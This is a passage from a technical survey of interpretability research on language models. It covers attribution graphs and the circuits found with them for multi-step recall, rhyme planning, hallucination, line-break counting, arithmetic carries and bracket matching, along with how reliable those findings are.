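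These predictions are very specific, since each substitution has one right outcome and the model gave it. The British Columbia features came from a prompt about Vancouver and produced "Victoria", and the China features came from a prompt about Shanghai and produced "Beijing". The model evidently combined the new place with the request for a capital. These results help to rule out the simpler explanation that the features represented the city in the prompt they came from, or just the best-known city in the region.

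The substitutions do not show how much the model normally relies on the two-step path. The injected features could override the shortcut from Dallas, which was still available, but this is not surprising at two or eight times a feature's usual strength. Lindsey and colleagues don't say how many substitutions they tried, and they don't compare the method with copying the model's whole internal state from the Oakland prompt, which requires no features. Earlier researchers had already found evidence that language models answer some questions in two steps, so the graph's contribution was to identify the particular groups of features to exchange.

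### A rhyme chosen before the line

Lindsey and colleagues next studied how the model writes a rhyming couplet. They gave it the first line, "He saw a carrot and had to grab it," and it continued with "His hunger was like a starving rabbit". They expected the model, which produces one token at a time, to begin the second line without regard to the rhyme and look for a rhyming word only at the end.

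The attribution graph for "rabbit" suggested that the model planned the rhyme in advance, because important features were active on the line break, before it had written any of the second line. Features on the word "it" activated features for words that rhyme with "it", and these activated features for two possible endings, "rabbit" and "habit". The "rabbit" features then helped produce the last word of the line. These features also respond when the model reads the word "rabbit", so they aren't used only for planning.

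To test this, the researchers changed the features at the line break and measured the probability of the last word. Given the rest of the line, the unmodified model chose "rabbit" 81 per cent of the time and "habit" 19 per cent. When they suppressed the rabbit features, "habit" rose to 95 per cent. When they suppressed the rhyming features and injected features for an "ee" sound, the most likely ending was "chimpanzee", at 42 per cent.

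To test whether location mattered, the researchers suppressed "rabbit" and "habit" and injected a feature for "green", taken from another poem, at each token position in turn. The ending changed only when they intervened at the line break. This control is important because if injecting "green" made the model more likely to write the word wherever they did it, the experiment would not be evidence of planning.

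The planned word also affected the words leading up to it. In the graph for "like", the rabbit features activated features that precede comparisons such as "like a". When the researchers suppressed the rabbit features, the model continued "His hunger was" with "a powerful habit" instead of "like a starving rabbit". The new ending still makes sense and leads to the other planned word, "habit".

They also let the model write the whole second line 500 times for each intervention. *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* gives these rates for the last word:

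| Condition | Most common last words |
|---|---|
| No intervention | habit 34%, it 34%, rabbit 22%, addict 3% |
| "Rabbit" and "habit" suppressed, "green" injected | green 73%, sheen 3%, red 2% |

"Rabbit" was not the most common ending when the model sampled words according to their probabilities. It appeared in the original line because the researchers had the model choose the most likely token at every step. In the redirected lines, the model also changed the earlier words to suit the new ending. One describes the carrot-picker as having "evaded the farmer, so youthful and green".

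For a broader test, Lindsey and colleagues injected "rabbit" and "green" into a random sample of 25 poems. The model ended its line with the injected word in 70 per cent of cases. After "The silver moon casts its gentle light," it normally wrote "Illuminating the peaceful night", but with "green" injected it wrote "Upon the meadow's verdant green". The new line makes sense but no longer rhymes. One of the published examples of success for "rabbit" ends in "hare", so the researchers may have counted close substitutes.

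The 70 per cent success rate for steering shows that in many poems a word represented at the line break can determine the end of the next line, but not that the model usually represents one there. Lindsey and colleagues found planned-word features in only about half the poems they investigated. Either the transcoder lacks features for the other planned words, or the model doesn't always plan. The researchers can't tell which, so someone who knew only this mechanism couldn't predict whether the model would plan a given new poem.

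The graph contributed more here than in the Dallas case because it contradicted what the researchers expected. Lindsey and colleagues argue that simpler tools may be enough to test a hypothesis, and that coming up with one is harder. They concede that they neither registered their hypotheses in advance nor made a blinded comparison, so their view that they would not have guessed many of the mechanisms is subjective.

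### Known names and invented answers

Language models sometimes state false information as fact, which is often called hallucination. Asked which sport Michael Batkin plays, Claude 3.5 Haiku replies that it can't find a record of a sports figure with that name. But when Lindsey and colleagues removed the conversational format and had the model continue the sentence "Michael Batkin plays the sport of", it wrote "Pickleball". Training as an assistant had evidently taught the model to decline in conversation, and the researchers looked for the circuit responsible.

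Researchers found that in Claude 3.5 Haiku, features for the conversational format directly activate a group of "can't answer" features. The model therefore declines by default and answers only when something suppresses these features. "Unknown name" features also promote declining, and they appear to be active by default whenever there is a name. When a question is about the basketball player Michael Jordan, features connected with him activate "known entity" and "known answer" features, which inhibit the "can't answer" group.

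An ordinary attribution graph would not show this mechanism, because it includes only active features, and the important "can't answer" features are inactive or weak on the Jordan prompt. The researchers found the mechanism by comparing the two prompts and adding the suppressed features to the Jordan graph.

Lindsey and colleagues predicted that activating the "known answer" features on the Batkin prompt would make the model invent a sport, and it named seemingly random sports, including chess. Inhibiting the same features on the Jordan prompt sometimes made the model reply with words such as "Hypothetical" or "Underspecified". Contrary to another prediction, activating the "unknown name" features on the Jordan prompt was not enough to make the model decline. The other interventions also had to be strong compared with the features' normal activity, and they conclude that they had probably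 found only part of the mechanism.

They then examined an error the model made without any intervention. Asked to name a paper by the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy, it gave "ImageNet Classification with Deep Convolutional Neural Networks", a famous paper in his field that he did not write. Asked the same about Josh Batson, one of the researchers on the project, it said it couldn't confidently name one. The circuit suggests that the model may recognize Karpathy's name, which may suppress the "can't answer" features even though the model doesn't know the answer.

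Several of the features the researchers had identified on the Jordan prompt were indeed active on the Karpathy prompt, though more weakly, and none was active on the Batson prompt. Inhibiting them strongly enough on the Karpathy prompt strengthened the "can't answer" features and made the model decline to answer. Activating them on the Batson prompt made the model invent a paper, and the effect grew with the strength of the intervention. Features identified on a question about basketball thus predicted the direction of the effect on questions about academic papers, so the finding generalizes at least that far.

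Turning the false answer into a refusal is still not a repair, because the researchers already knew that the answer was wrong. Permanently inhibiting the "known answer" features would presumably also suppress correct answers, since the same intervention disrupted the answer about Michael Jordan. Lindsey and colleagues don't report how often the mechanism accounts for invented answers, or whether the strength of these features could predict them across a large set of questions. Ferrando and colleagues had already used sparse autoencoders to find features for known and unknown entities, and had changed those features to cause refusals and invented answers. The attribution graphs added an account of what activates these features and what they inhibit.

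### Features that carry over to other prompts

The Karpathy case depended on reusing features from another prompt. Lindsey and colleagues found a more exact example in arithmetic. For "36+59=", one path estimates the size of the sum and another computes its last digit. The second path includes a feature that activates when a number ending in 6 is added to one ending in 9, and promotes answers ending in 5.

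The same feature was active in a list of academic references, after the journal name *Polymer*, the volume number 36 and the first digit of the year. The journal's volume numbers count up from its founding, and adding 36 to 1959 gives the right year, 1995. The researchers replaced the feature with one for adding two numbers that end in 9, which should change the year's last digit to 8. According to *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, the probability of "1998" rose from 0.1 to 66.6 per cent, and that of "1995" fell from 98.6 to 18.2 per cent. The feature's role in plain sums therefore predicted which wrong year the replacement would make most likely in a reference, where no addition is written out.

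Predictions this detailed sometimes fail. Ameisen and colleagues suppressed the feature for the final 6 in "36+59", and the model answered 98, as if it had added 9 to 9 in the last column. By the same reasoning, suppressing the feature for the final 9 should have given 92, but the model answered 91. They warn against reading much into the exact digits.

The researchers also asked the model for the opposite of "small" in English, French and Chinese, and replaced its features for opposites with features for synonyms taken from an English prompt. The model gave a synonym in the right language each time, although the injected features had to be six times as strong as on the original prompt. The graphs overlapped less than this result might suggest. Of the 27 features in the groups shared between languages, 20 were active on all three prompts, but only 10 survived pruning in all three graphs.

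The transcoder often has many narrow features where a person would expect a single general one. Ameisen and colleagues wrote 12 prompts that Claude 3.5 Haiku completes with "during" and found no feature that was active on all of them. A label such as "say during" may therefore describe different features on different prompts, and a researcher who reuses a group of features from one graph can miss others that have the same function on other prompts. The features also became less general as the transcoder grew, so training a larger one would not solve the problem.

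### How well the graphs predict interventions

Ameisen and colleagues also tested more systematically how well the graphs agreed with interventions. On 20 prompts, they ablated each feature in the graph, measured how much later features changed, and compared these changes with the influences given in the graph. The rank correlation was 0.72, where 1 would mean that the graph ranked all the effects correctly. Few pairs of features had a large influence in the graph but no effect in the experiment, or the reverse. But these ablations used constrained patching over three layers, so some of the agreement is automatic here too.

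In a harder test of the local replacement model for the 18-layer model, they made the same change in it and in the original, then compared how the effects spread through the later layers. One layer after the intervention, the two sets of effects had a cosine similarity of about 0.8, where 1 means exactly the same direction, and the squared error was about 40 per cent of the size of the effect. The errors compounded from layer to layer, and the sizes of the effects became much less accurate than their directions. Larger transcoders did somewhat worse on both. Predictions for distant layers are therefore much less reliable than those for nearby ones, although only comparisons at more distant layers test more than the arithmetic of the graph.

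The case studies succeeded partly because their tests were less demanding. The researchers usually changed whole groups of features and checked only whether other groups and the output moved in the expected direction. They also tried several end layers for each intervention and typically used the one with the largest effect. They often had to push features far beyond their normal range, such as ten or fifteen times their usual activity in the couplet. Ameisen and colleagues think this is necessary because the features capture only part of the mechanism, so the rest of the model still promotes the original answer. The interventions show that the features can control an answer, but they are weaker evidence of how much the features normally contribute to it.

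### Where attention decides the answer

Fixing the attention patterns makes the graphs possible, but it leaves out why a head attends where it does. In an example from Ameisen and colleagues, a text mentions "Aunt Sally" and later ends at "Aunt", and the model predicts "Sally". An induction head would explain this, because it attends to the token that followed "Aunt" earlier. The attribution graph shows only that the earlier "Sally" promoted the later one. Elhage and colleagues explained the missing step for toy models in 2021, and Ameisen and colleagues acknowledge that the new method might be seen as a regression in this respect.

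The same thing happened when they gave Claude 3.5 Haiku a multiple-choice question about the year the Second World War ended. According to the graph, the model answered "B" because of the letter B beside the right option, but the graph did not show how the model had identified 1945 as the right year. The indirect-object circuit would presumably cause similar trouble, since its S-inhibition heads work by changing where the name movers attend. A graph might show the name "Mary" being copied to the end of the sentence without explaining why the model copied it instead of "John".

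Lindsey and colleagues estimate that attribution graphs gave them satisfying insight into about a quarter of the prompts they tried, though they say the figure is hard to determine precisely. The published cases come from that quarter, and the researchers call them a biased sample. They say that even in these cases they describe only a small fraction of what the model does. They also chose which cases to pursue before running the interventions, so the high success rate of the Dallas substitutions does not apply to attribution graphs in general. For safety audits, they advise giving little weight to a failure to find a problem, because the method has a significant chance of missing one.

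## Replications and practical uses of attribution graphs, 2025 to 2026

The Claude 3.5 Haiku cases came from researchers at the only company that could examine the model's weights. Within months, other groups had rebuilt the method for open models. Researchers then tried attribution graphs on practical problems, such as detecting errors in a model's reasoning, and tested how well the graphs predict the effect of changing a feature.

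### The method on open models

Lindsey, Ameisen and colleagues from Anthropic, Decode, EleutherAI, Goodfire and Google DeepMind reviewed the early replications. Participants in an Anthropic fellowship programme had released circuit-tracer, a library that builds attribution graphs for open models. It first supported Gemma-2-2B and a Llama model with 1 billion parameters, and later Qwen3-4B. EleutherAI released a second library, and Goodfire wrote its own version. By the time of the review, people had generated over 7,000 graphs on Neuronpedia, a website that lets them do so without using their own hardware.

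Gemma-2-2B also answers the Dallas question in two steps, as Claude 3.5 Haiku did. It completes "The state containing Dallas has its capital in" by activating Texas features and then features that promote "Austin". The graphs for both models also have shortcuts straight from Dallas to Austin. The review describes only Gemma-2-2B's graph for this prompt, not the substitution of another state, which was the best test in Claude 3.5 Haiku.

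Hanna and Mueller used attribution graphs to find features in Llama-3.2-1B that mark where a clause ends. The model relies on them for fragments like "Because the suspect changed the file", which can continue with "he was arrested" or with "was discarded". Intervening on these features changed how the model continued the fragment.

The results on rhyming were less clear. To find a word that rhymes with "bent", models seem to combine features for "-ent" with features for words that end in "-nt", "-en" and even "-es". The reviewers can't tell whether the models really rely on these rough cues or whether the transcoder has split one feature into several.

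The review's examples don't include planning a rhyme at the line break or refusing by default to answer questions about unknown people. Their absence is only weak evidence that small models lack these mechanisms, because the reviewers say the behaviours they could study in small models were often less "exciting". In many other cases, the graphs contained so many error nodes that the researchers couldn't trace the important circuits.

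For addition, attribution graphs conflict with earlier evidence that language models place numbers on a helix and add them by trigonometry. The graphs show many separate features, each for a particular combination of inputs, like entries in a lookup table. The reviewers suggest that transcoders "shatter" the helix because they are trained to preserve information but not its geometry. A graph can therefore show how a model computed 57 + 39 without directly revealing how it adds numbers in general.

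The reviewers also compared transcoders on GPT-2 by replacement score, the share of influence on the output that a graph traces back to the input tokens instead of to error nodes. Cross-layer transcoders scored higher than separate ones for each layer, though not dramatically, even with the same number of parameters. A transcoder that imitates the model's outputs better is not always better for tracing its circuits. Training one transcoder further to imitate GPT-2's outputs reduced its divergence from the model from 0.33 to 0.20, but its replacement score fell slightly, from 0.723 to 0.705.

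### A mechanism that researchers already knew

When researchers already know a mechanism, they can check whether an attribution graph recovers it. Goodfire's *Replicating Circuit Tracing for a Simple Known Mechanism* uses prompts such as "The war lasted from the year 1711 to 17", which GPT-2 small should complete with a number above 11. In 2023, Hanna, Liu and Variengien found MLP neurons that raise the logits of later years and lower those of earlier ones, whatever the starting year.

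The Goodfire researchers trained a cross-layer transcoder with about 590,000 features and drew an attribution graph for the 1711 prompt. They selected the 16 most influential features for each of the ten most likely outputs, then measured how each feature affected every possible ending for about 100 starting years.

They found the features they expected, which favour large numbers, but these worked differently from the neurons found in 2023. The feature with the most influence on the answer "18" suppressed endings below about 12 and favoured those above 60, almost regardless of the starting year. It could therefore promote "62" after 1790. Another feature was active only for starting years from 6 to 14 and promoted endings from 10 to about 30. A third kind promoted even endings after odd starting years, which seems useless for the task.

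The researchers used the graph to find relevant features, but someone who had seen only the 1711 graph could easily have mistaken the first feature for a general greater-than detector and made wrong predictions about 1790. The researchers found the difference by running the other years. They also hand-picked the features they describe, choosing particularly clear or interesting ones. The joint review suggests that sparse transcoders tend to produce such narrow features, and that a set of graphs for many inputs might give a more general picture of the circuit.

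### Predicting errors from the shape of a graph

In *Verifying Chain-of-Thought Reasoning via Its Computational Graph*, Zhao, Koishekenov and colleagues at Meta (2025) trained a classifier on many attribution graphs instead of interpreting them one by one. They studied the chain of thought of Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, the intermediate steps it writes before its answer, to find out whether graphs of correct steps differ from graphs of wrong ones.

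They replaced the model's MLP layers with transcoders, drew a graph for each step and pruned it. They then reduced each graph to a list of statistics of three kinds:

- overall measures, such as the number of active features and how confident the model was in the next token
- the activation and influence of the features, and how many were active in each layer
- the structure of the connections, such as their density and the length of the shortest path from an input token to the output

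A standard classifier learned to tell correct steps from wrong ones using these statistics. The steps came from synthetic Boolean expressions, synthetic arithmetic and GSM8K, a set of school maths word problems. A larger language model judged whether each step was correct. For the two synthetic tasks, a program also checked each step, and the researchers kept only the steps on which both agreed. They also discarded all steps after the first error in a chain, because it is unclear whether a valid calculation that uses a wrong number from an earlier step counts as correct.

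The scores below measure how well each method ranks wrong steps above correct ones, on a scale where guessing scores 50 and a perfect ranking scores 100. The probes are simple classifiers trained on the model's activations.

| Task | Steps that are wrong | Graph classifier | Better of two probes | Best of all other methods |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Boolean | 0.2% | 75.9 | 53.6 | 58.8 |
| Arithmetic | 1.2% | 92.5 | 54.4 | 76.5 |
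| GSM8K | 6.6% | 70.2 | 56.0 | 62.6 |

The graph classifier outperformed the other methods on every task, but because errors are rare, even its best score would mean many false alarms. To catch 95 per cent of the wrong arithmetic steps, it would also have to flag 37 per cent of the correct ones. Only 1.2 per cent of steps were wrong, so about 97 of every 100 flags would be false alarms.

The comparison also does not show how much the graphs themselves contributed. The strongest competing method on arithmetic and GSM8K needs no training and uses only the model's output scores, whereas the graph classifier was trained on labelled errors. The probes were also trained on labels, but they used only the average activation over a step. Of the three kinds of statistics, the structure of the connections mattered least. Leaving it out lowered the arithmetic score only from 92.5 to 90.9, while leaving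 out the activation and influence statistics lowered it to 88.3. A classifier that used only the features' activations and the model's confidence, without a graph, might have done nearly as well.

In one variant, Zhao and colleagues built the graph at the end of the previous step, before the model had written any of the step being classified. The classifier scored 68.7 on Boolean expressions, 86.0 on arithmetic and 70.3 on GSM8K, so it can partly predict an error before the model makes it. It relies on a statistical pattern in past errors, whereas a prediction from a circuit would be derived from an understanding of how the model does arithmetic.

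The pattern also transferred poorly between tasks:

| Trained on | Score on Boolean | Score on arithmetic | Score on GSM8K |
|---|---|---|---|
| Boolean | 75.9 | 69.6 | 44.4 |
| Arithmetic | 61.6 | 92.5 | 57.0 |
| GSM8K | 45.8 | 55.1 | 70.2 |
| All three | 65.2 | 90.5 | 70.6 |

A classifier trained on arithmetic was worse at finding errors in GSM8K than the best method that used only output scores, even though GSM8K problems involve arithmetic. In two cases, a classifier trained on one task and tested on another scored below 50. Training on all three tasks gave good results on arithmetic and GSM8K, so one classifier can learn several patterns of error, but it needs labelled errors from each kind of task.

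Some of the labels are also doubtful. When people checked about 700 of the synthetic steps, they agreed with the language model's judgement on 84.1 per cent and with one another on 87.3 per cent. Most disagreements were about steps that came after a first error, and the researchers later removed those steps. They tested only one model. They say the method takes orders of magnitude more computation than competing methods, so they offer it as a scientific tool rather than a practical checker.

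### Two corrected calculations

Zhao and colleagues also tried to correct errors that the classifier had flagged. Asked to evaluate 7 × ((5 + 9) + 7), the model found that 5 + 9 = 14, but then multiplied 14 by 7 instead of first adding the other 7. In the graph, a last-layer feature that the researchers associated with multiplication was strongly active. They ran the model again up to the error and held this feature at zero. The model then wrote 14 + 7 = 21 and reached the right answer, 147.

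In the other case, the model evaluated −(5 + 4 × 9) as −42 because it subtracted 41 from −1. The researchers guessed that it had failed to treat the minus sign as multiplication by −1. They amplified a multiplication feature just before the error, and the model answered −41.

The researchers describe only these two corrections and don't say how many they attempted. They also report no comparison with suppressing or amplifying other features at the same moment. In both cases they already knew what the error was, as in the correction of GPT-2 medium's colour answers. The corrections support the labels they gave to two features, but a general repair would also need a rule for when to intervene, since the model often does have to multiply.

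### How Claude 3.5 Haiku counts the characters in a line

Old emails, source code and court rulings often have a maximum line length. To continue such a text, a language model has to predict the line breaks, although its input tokens don't show how many characters they contain. *When Models Manipulate Manifolds* (Gurnee, Ameisen et al., 2025) investigates how Claude 3.5 Haiku does this.

In their main example, lines can have up to 50 characters, and the text stops at "also called", 42 characters into a line. The next word is "aluminum", which needs ten characters including the space and the full stop. The model should therefore break the line first, and it gives a line break a probability of 79 per cent. According to Gurnee and colleagues, it gets there in four steps:

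1. Attention heads in the first two layers estimate the number of characters since the last line break. They work out roughly how many tokens have passed, allow about four characters for each, and adjust for long or short tokens.
2. At each line break, heads make a similar estimate of the length of the line that has just ended.
3. "Boundary heads" compare the two numbers. They attend to the earlier line break when the current count is slightly below the length of the earlier line.
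4. Features late in the model combine the number of characters left with the length of the likely next word, and they promote a line break if the word won't fit.

The model's average activations for counts from 1 to 150 lie along a twisting curve, mostly within six dimensions of the residual stream, so the count isn't stored as one quantity that simply grows. Ten features each cover part of the curve, such as counts from 35 to 55. When the researchers replaced the part of the activations in those six dimensions with its average value for a different count, the model changed its prediction of a line break. Ablating that part greatly increased the loss only where the next token was a line break.

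An ordinary attribution graph would have missed the third step, so the researchers added a later technique that traces a head's attention back to pairs of features. In the strongest pair for boundary detection, one feature represented a previous line of 40 to 60 characters and the other represented a current count of 35 to 50.

After finding one boundary head, the researchers correctly predicted that the model would need others, because a single head's output varies almost entirely along one direction and the first head's output was similar with 5 and with 17 characters left. They then found more boundary heads in the same layer that respond most strongly at other distances, so the heads' combined output distinguishes all the cases. Researchers predict a model's parts in advance less often than they predict its output.

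The team also gives informal evidence about what the features contributed. To test whether features were useful, they first tried to explain the behaviour with probes and patching alone, and made little progress. They later realized they had been looking for quantities the model doesn't represent cleanly. No second team worked without features for comparison.

### Text that disrupts the count

Gurnee and colleagues then used the mechanism to mislead the model. They examined the counting heads in other kinds of text and found an exception in git diffs, which record changes to source code. In a diff, "@@" separates a block's location from its contents. Some heads that normally attend from one line break to the previous one attended to "@@" instead, which makes sense if the count should start after the marker.

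The researchers predicted that "@@" would also draw the heads' attention in ordinary prose, where it has no such meaning. They inserted it into the aluminum text without changing the line's length. The heads then attended to "@@" as well as to the earlier line break, and the model no longer reliably predicted a line break.

As a control, they inserted 180 different pairs of characters in the same places. Most pairs moderately reduced the probability of a line break, but a line break usually remained the model's top prediction. A few pairs, including "@@", ">>" and "}}", disrupted the prediction substantially, and most of these were related to code or served as separators. Many of the disruptive pairs also drew the counting heads' attention away from the line break, as the proposed mechanism requires.

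The effect also appeared when the model had to compare the lengths of two pieces of text. If the text after "@@" was longer than the other option, the model chose the other option as the shorter one. We would expect this if the model counted only from "@@" onwards, so the result supports a specific miscount rather than general confusion.

Few people would have guessed that "@@" affects line breaks, whereas repeating "Mary" in a prompt to mislead GPT-2 small is a fairly obvious idea. But the researchers found "@@" by watching the heads on other text, not by deriving it from the counting algorithm. In the control experiment, they also found other disruptive pairs by looking only at the model's output. A search like that would have found "@@" too, but it would not have explained why it worked.

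Other researchers have since looked for the same curve in open models. T-Tech's *Chasing the Counting Manifold in Open LLMs* reports that a model's size alone doesn't determine how well it predicts line breaks. Sparse autoencoder features in these models also track position within a line, but their automatically generated descriptions often omit their role in counting.

*Neural Geometry as a Learning Signal* (2026) fits an idealized helix to a model's fifth-layer activations. The fit was good for counts from 20 to 150 (R² = 0.69, where 1 is perfect) but poor when the range extended to 300 (R² = 0.18). Ablating the helix had little effect on line-break errors at shorter widths but increased them at larger ones. This seems to conflict with the ablation in Claude 3.5 Haiku, where removing the six-dimensional part greatly increased the loss on line breaks. But the idealized helix has only three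 dimensions, so enough of the count may have survived outside it.

### Features that a graph leaves out

An attribution graph includes only active features, so it can't predict when an intervention will activate a new one. *Sparse Autoencoder Attribution Graphs Are Decided at the Margin* (Li, 2026) measured how much this matters for sparse autoencoders that keep a fixed number of features active at each token.

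A top-k autoencoder gives every feature a score, keeps the k highest and sets the rest to zero. Suppose it keeps two features, and the three highest scores are 5, 3.1 and 3. If an intervention raises the third score by only 0.2, to 3.2, that feature's activation jumps from 0 to 3.2, and the second feature's falls from 3.1 to 0. An ordinary graph predicts no change in either activation.

Li tested pairs of autoencoders on successive layers of Pythia-70M and Pythia-160M. Setting one feature to zero changed which features were active in the next layer in 74 to 89 per cent of cases. The features that switched on or off accounted for most of the total change in activations. Li therefore compared two ways of predicting the new activations:

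ordinary graph: z + PΔ

margin graph: TopK(s + Δ)

Here s contains the original scores, z the original activations and Δ the predicted changes in the scores. P discards the changes for initially inactive features, and TopK selects the k highest scores again. Li scored each prediction by dividing the size of its error by the size of the real change, so a prediction of no change would score 1.

On the main pair of autoencoders, the ordinary graph had a median error of 0.739, not much better than predicting no change. The margin graph reduced the error to 0.121. For autoencoders that keep every feature with a positive score, the ordinary graph's error was only 0.075, because their features switch on gradually from zero. The ordinary graph's weakness therefore depends heavily on how the autoencoder selects its features. The transcoders of Zhao and colleagues also keep a fixed number of features,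 128 in each layer, so their graphs probably have the same weakness, but Li didn't test transcoders.

The margin graph predicted the features more accurately than the ordinary graph but predicted the model's behaviour less accurately. Li inserted each graph's predicted activations into Pythia-70M and measured how well they reproduced the change in the model's preference for the right verb form, as in "the teachers are". Over 4,893 interventions, the average error was 0.146 logits for the ordinary graph, 0.285 for the margin graph and 0.237 for predicting no change.

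The sudden jumps come partly from the autoencoder rather than the model it describes. When features switch on and off, their combined effect is larger than the real change in the model's activations. In the real model, a change in the autoencoder's error term cancels the excess, but the inserted activations left the error term unchanged, so the excess remained. A graph can be wrong about which features an intervention activates and still predict the output fairly well, at least for this task and this small model.

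For a few interventions, rerunning the next part of the model is simpler and better than using the margin graph. It gives the exact answer, and it took less than a third as long for the 48 interventions that Li timed at one position.

### Failures on ordinary benchmarks

Most attribution graphs describe short prompts that researchers chose or wrote themselves. In *Contrastive Attribution in the Wild*, Tan, Zhang and colleagues (2026) instead collected 926 failures by small Qwen3 models on four standard benchmarks for instruction following, mathematics, coding and agent tasks. The agent tasks averaged more than 12,000 tokens. Because transcoders take a lot of compute to train for each model and are usually limited to short prompts, Tan and colleagues built their graphs with layer-wise relevance propagation.

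They began with the first token at which an answer went wrong and found an alternative token that would have corrected it. They then divided the difference between the two tokens' logits among the inputs to the last layer, divided each share among the inputs to the layer before, and so on back to the prompt. The nodes of the resulting graph are whole activation vectors at each token and layer, not features that a person can label.

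Most failures were unsuitable for this analysis. Tan and colleagues kept a failure only if the model had clearly preferred the wrong token and replacing that one token led it to a correct answer. This left 41 per cent of the mathematics failures and 17 to 21 per cent of the others.

For instruction following, coding and agent tasks, a map of which prompt tokens influenced the choice was enough to explain most of the remaining cases, without any graph of the model's internals. The most common problem was that the model gave too little weight to a relevant word. In one case, the prompt prohibited commas, but the word "commas" did not make the comma the model wrote any less likely. The graphs helped with some other cases, but many of the mathematics failures remained unexplained, such as one where the model wrote 1.40 instead of 1.41 for 1.0175^20. Tan and colleagues think explaining these would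 take a more detailed graph, at the level of neurons. Two of them judged by hand whether a case was explained, so the results depend partly on what they accepted as an explanation.

Hiding an average of about two of the most influential prompt tokens in the simpler maps was enough to stop the model from choosing the wrong token, so a developer could use a map to decide which words of a prompt to rewrite. Tan and colleagues also propose giving such tokens more weight in training, but they didn't train a model this way. Zhao and colleagues went further by changing features while the model ran, but only to correct two calculations. Neither group reports a lasting fix in a released model.

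## Other predicted failures and repairs, and tests across many tasks, 2023 to 2026

Attribution graphs leave out so much of a large model that they rarely show exactly which inputs will fail. Researchers can predict failures more precisely in models that are very small, or that they trained to be easy to interpret. In two such models, one for addition and one for Python code, the mechanism gives a rule that a reader can check by hand. In 2025, another group used a circuit to patch a known failure in full-sized language models. Others have tested across several tasks whether knowing a mechanism helps to predict or edit behaviour.

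### A carry that travels too far

Quirke and Barez (2023), in *Understanding Addition in Transformers*, trained a transformer with one layer and three attention heads to add five-digit numbers. Given a question such as "54321+77779=", the model outputs a six-digit answer, starting with the highest digit. Carries move from right to left, but the model outputs the thousands before the hundreds, so it must compute from the question alone whether a carry will arrive.

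Quirke and Barez used attention patterns and ablations to work out how it does this for the middle digits of the answer. Let sᵢ be the sum of the two digits in column i, with the units as column 0. One head finds the last digit of sᵢ. Another checks whether the column to the right adds up to 10 or more, or to exactly 9. The remaining head checks whether the column after that adds up to 10 or more. The MLP layer combines the results:

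answer digit i = last digit of (sᵢ + c)

Here c is 1 if sᵢ₋₁ is at least 10, or if sᵢ₋₁ is 9 and sᵢ₋₂ is at least 10. Otherwise c is 0.

The second condition handles a carry that passes through a 9. In 45 + 55, the units make 10 and the tens make 9, so the carry from the units turns the tens into 10 and moves on to the hundreds. The model does well on such sums. In 445 + 555, the carry has to pass through two nines:

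| Column | Sum of its digits | Sum one column to the right | Sum two columns to the right | Digit by the model's rule | Correct digit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Thousands | 0 | 9 | 9 | 0 | 1 |
| Hundreds | 9 | 9 | 10 | 0 | 0 |
| Tens | 9 | 10 | – | 0 | 0 |
| Units | 10 | – | – | 0 | 0 |

The rule misses the carry into the thousands because the carry starts three columns away, before two columns that each sum to nine. It therefore gives 0000 instead of 1000. If every digit is equally likely, only about 1.4 per cent of five-digit sums contain a carry followed by two such columns, so a model could get all of them wrong and still look very accurate.

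Quirke and Barez report that the loss on these sums was high and erratic during training, even though they had added extra examples of them to the training data. A high loss shows that the model does badly on these sums, but not that it writes 0000. Their figures for the end of training also seem to conflict with the claim, because the loss was below 0.001 for sums in which a carry passes through a 9 and 0.021 for sums without any carry. However, the first group mixes easy cases like 45 + 55 with hard ones, and Quirke and Barez consider the breakdown uninformative because some kinds of sum are much more common than others.

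They write that they predicted the failure by analysis and then confirmed it by experiment, but the paper shows the high losses before it explains what the heads do. Someone who knew only that the model works from left to right could have guessed that long carries would cause trouble. Knowing what the heads do also makes it possible to predict the exact limit, which is that the model can handle one nine but not two. A second model, with a different random start, training algorithm and answer format, had the same strength and weakness.

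### Counting brackets by averaging

Larger networks are harder to understand because each neuron has so many connections. In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, Gao, Rajaram and colleagues at OpenAI (2025) trained transformers similar to GPT-2 on Python code, but with very few connections. After every training step, they set all but the largest weights in each matrix to zero. In their sparsest models, only about one weight in 1,000 is nonzero.

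They wrote 20 simple tasks, each a choice between two possible next tokens, and searched for the smallest set of components that could do each task while everything else stayed at its average activation. The resulting circuits were about 16 times smaller than those in ordinary, dense models with a similar loss. The circuit that closes a string with the same kind of quotation mark that opened it has 12 nodes and 9 connections. Removing only the circuits severely damaged performance, so these models don't seem to have backup components like those in GPT-2 small's indirect-object circuit.

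In one task, the model has to close a Python list with "]" if it is a simple list, or with "]]" if it is a list inside another list. Gao and colleagues found three steps:

1. The token "[" activates an open-bracket detector.
2. An attention head in layer 2 gives equal weight to every token so far, so its output is the detector's average value over the text.
3. A head in layer 4 promotes "]]" only if this average exceeds a threshold.

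An average is an unreliable substitute for a count. If the detector has a value of 1 at every "[" and 0 elsewhere, then

depth signal = number of open brackets / number of tokens

After 20 tokens, the signal is 1/20 = 0.05 in a simple list and 2/20 = 0.10 in a nested one, so a threshold of 0.07 would separate them. After 40 tokens, the signal in the nested list falls to 2/40 = 0.05, below the threshold, so the model should wrongly write "]". Stray open brackets earlier in the text should raise the signal and make the model write "]]" after a simple list.

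Gao and colleagues confirmed both predictions. A code comment with unmatched brackets made the model close a simple list with "]]", and long nested lists made it write "]". The errors on long lists varied with the strength of the depth signal and occurred in the full model, not just in the isolated circuit.

The averaging rule predicts too few closing brackets for long lists and too many when there are stray brackets. A programmer might have tried either input without reading any weights, but couldn't have predicted which mistake to expect just from knowing that models have difficulty with long or confusing text.

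Long lists also misled dense models of similar ability, so the failure isn't limited to sparse models. This is weaker evidence that the dense models count by averaging, because they might lose track of a long list for another reason. Gao and colleagues' claim about dense models covers only long lists. The evidence for a shared mechanism would be better if stray brackets also caused the opposite error in dense models.

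Gao and colleagues connected sparse and dense models more directly by training sparse models together with a four-layer dense one, using learned maps to translate between their activations. In one sparse model they found a channel that represents the type of quotation mark. They changed its value from double to single, translated the change and applied it to the dense model, which became much more likely to close the string with a single quotation mark. A similar intervention on a channel for whether a line of code should end in a colon had a weaker effect. They chose both channels by hand and describe these results as preliminary.

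Even in a sparse model, Gao and colleagues spent about a day interpreting each of three circuits, which they had chosen because they looked simple. The bracket circuit's six channels have 283 connections to the rest of the model, and the description of the circuit leaves out 59 other components. Sparse models also need 100 to 1,000 times as much computation as dense models of the same ability, so Gao and colleagues don't expect them to compete with the largest models. *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (2026) reports that a large share of the weights in sparse models can be explained one by one, but that this isn't true of dense models.

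### A word repeated too many times

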